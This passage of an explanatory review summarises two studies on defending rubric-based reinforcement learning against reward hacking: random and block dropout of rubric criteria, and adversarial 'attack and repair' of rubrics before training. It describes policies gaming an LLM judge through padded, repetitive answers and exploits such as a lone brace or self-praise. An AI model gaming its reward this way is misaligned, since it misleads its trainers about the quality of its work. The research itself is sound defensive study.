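In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested their remedy on policies that were learning from the reward. At each training step, they removed roughly 30% or 50% of the criteria at random, always leaving at least three, and calculated the weighted reward from the rest. If a step drops the criterion about suggesting a dish for the kidney beans, a chilli recipe adds nothing to the reward at that step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so the answers could still be compared.

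The method should make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average before the total is divided by the weights, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. With d as an answer's lead on one criterion and f as the chance of dropping it, the variance of the total lead is:

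variance = f(1 − f) · sum of d² over all criteria

This gives 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A noisier reward should slow learning, so the policy should take longer to pick up a trick that satisfies only one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to separate test questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. Undeserved credit is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met but Claude did not.

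| Training data and method | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Undeserved credit, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, about 50% dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Late in science training with the full rubric, every answer ran to the maximum length, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. The policies trained with dropout kept more variety in their answers.

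The best scores with and without dropout hardly differ in medicine, and in science the gap is only 2.3 points. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would therefore get most of the benefit without dropout. Finding that moment with Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as with GPT-4o-mini, whereas dropout needs no extra judge calls. The signal Mahmoud and colleagues found, which compares the policy's behaviour with and without the rubric in its prompt, might be a cheaper way to tell when to stop.

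Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raises this to 50%. It gave higher scores than ordinary dropout in both fields and at all three model sizes.

Dropping too much of the rubric is harmful. At 60%, the medical score was half a point lower than with the full rubric. Giving more weight instead to the criteria on which answers differed most led to an even lower score of 27.0.

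Dropout doesn't make the judge more accurate. GPT-4o-mini still gave undeserved credit on more than a third of the medical criteria, and a trick that satisfies most criteria at once would still work whichever ones were dropped. A stronger training judge deals with these errors more directly, as Mahmoud and colleagues' runs showed, but costs more at every step.

### Attacking the rubric before training starts

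In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find a rubric's gaps before a policy does. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is bad, and another confirms that the flaw is serious. A third model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. The cycle repeats up to seven times and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change.

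In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric adds a check for that error. Adding text to an answer can make it fail a check like this, which isn't true of most of the criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, counting a pair as right if the better answer scored higher. The repaired rubrics were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best of the other methods. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model looked for gaps without writing any answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric.

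The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning, across three policies. This is better evidence than pair accuracy alone, because the policies could adapt to the rubrics. But a higher final score doesn't show how much of the remaining reward was undeserved, which Yang, Guo and colleagues measured with their second judge.

The attacks and repairs take several model calls per prompt, all before training. The repairs can only close gaps that the attacks expose. The attacker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was prompted to write plausible bad answers and might never produce a lone "{" or a page of self-praise. A policy that generates hundreds of answers at every step may well find an exploit the attacker missed, so the strongest version of this method would collect the policy's own high-scoring bad answers during training and use them in the next round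 of repairs.
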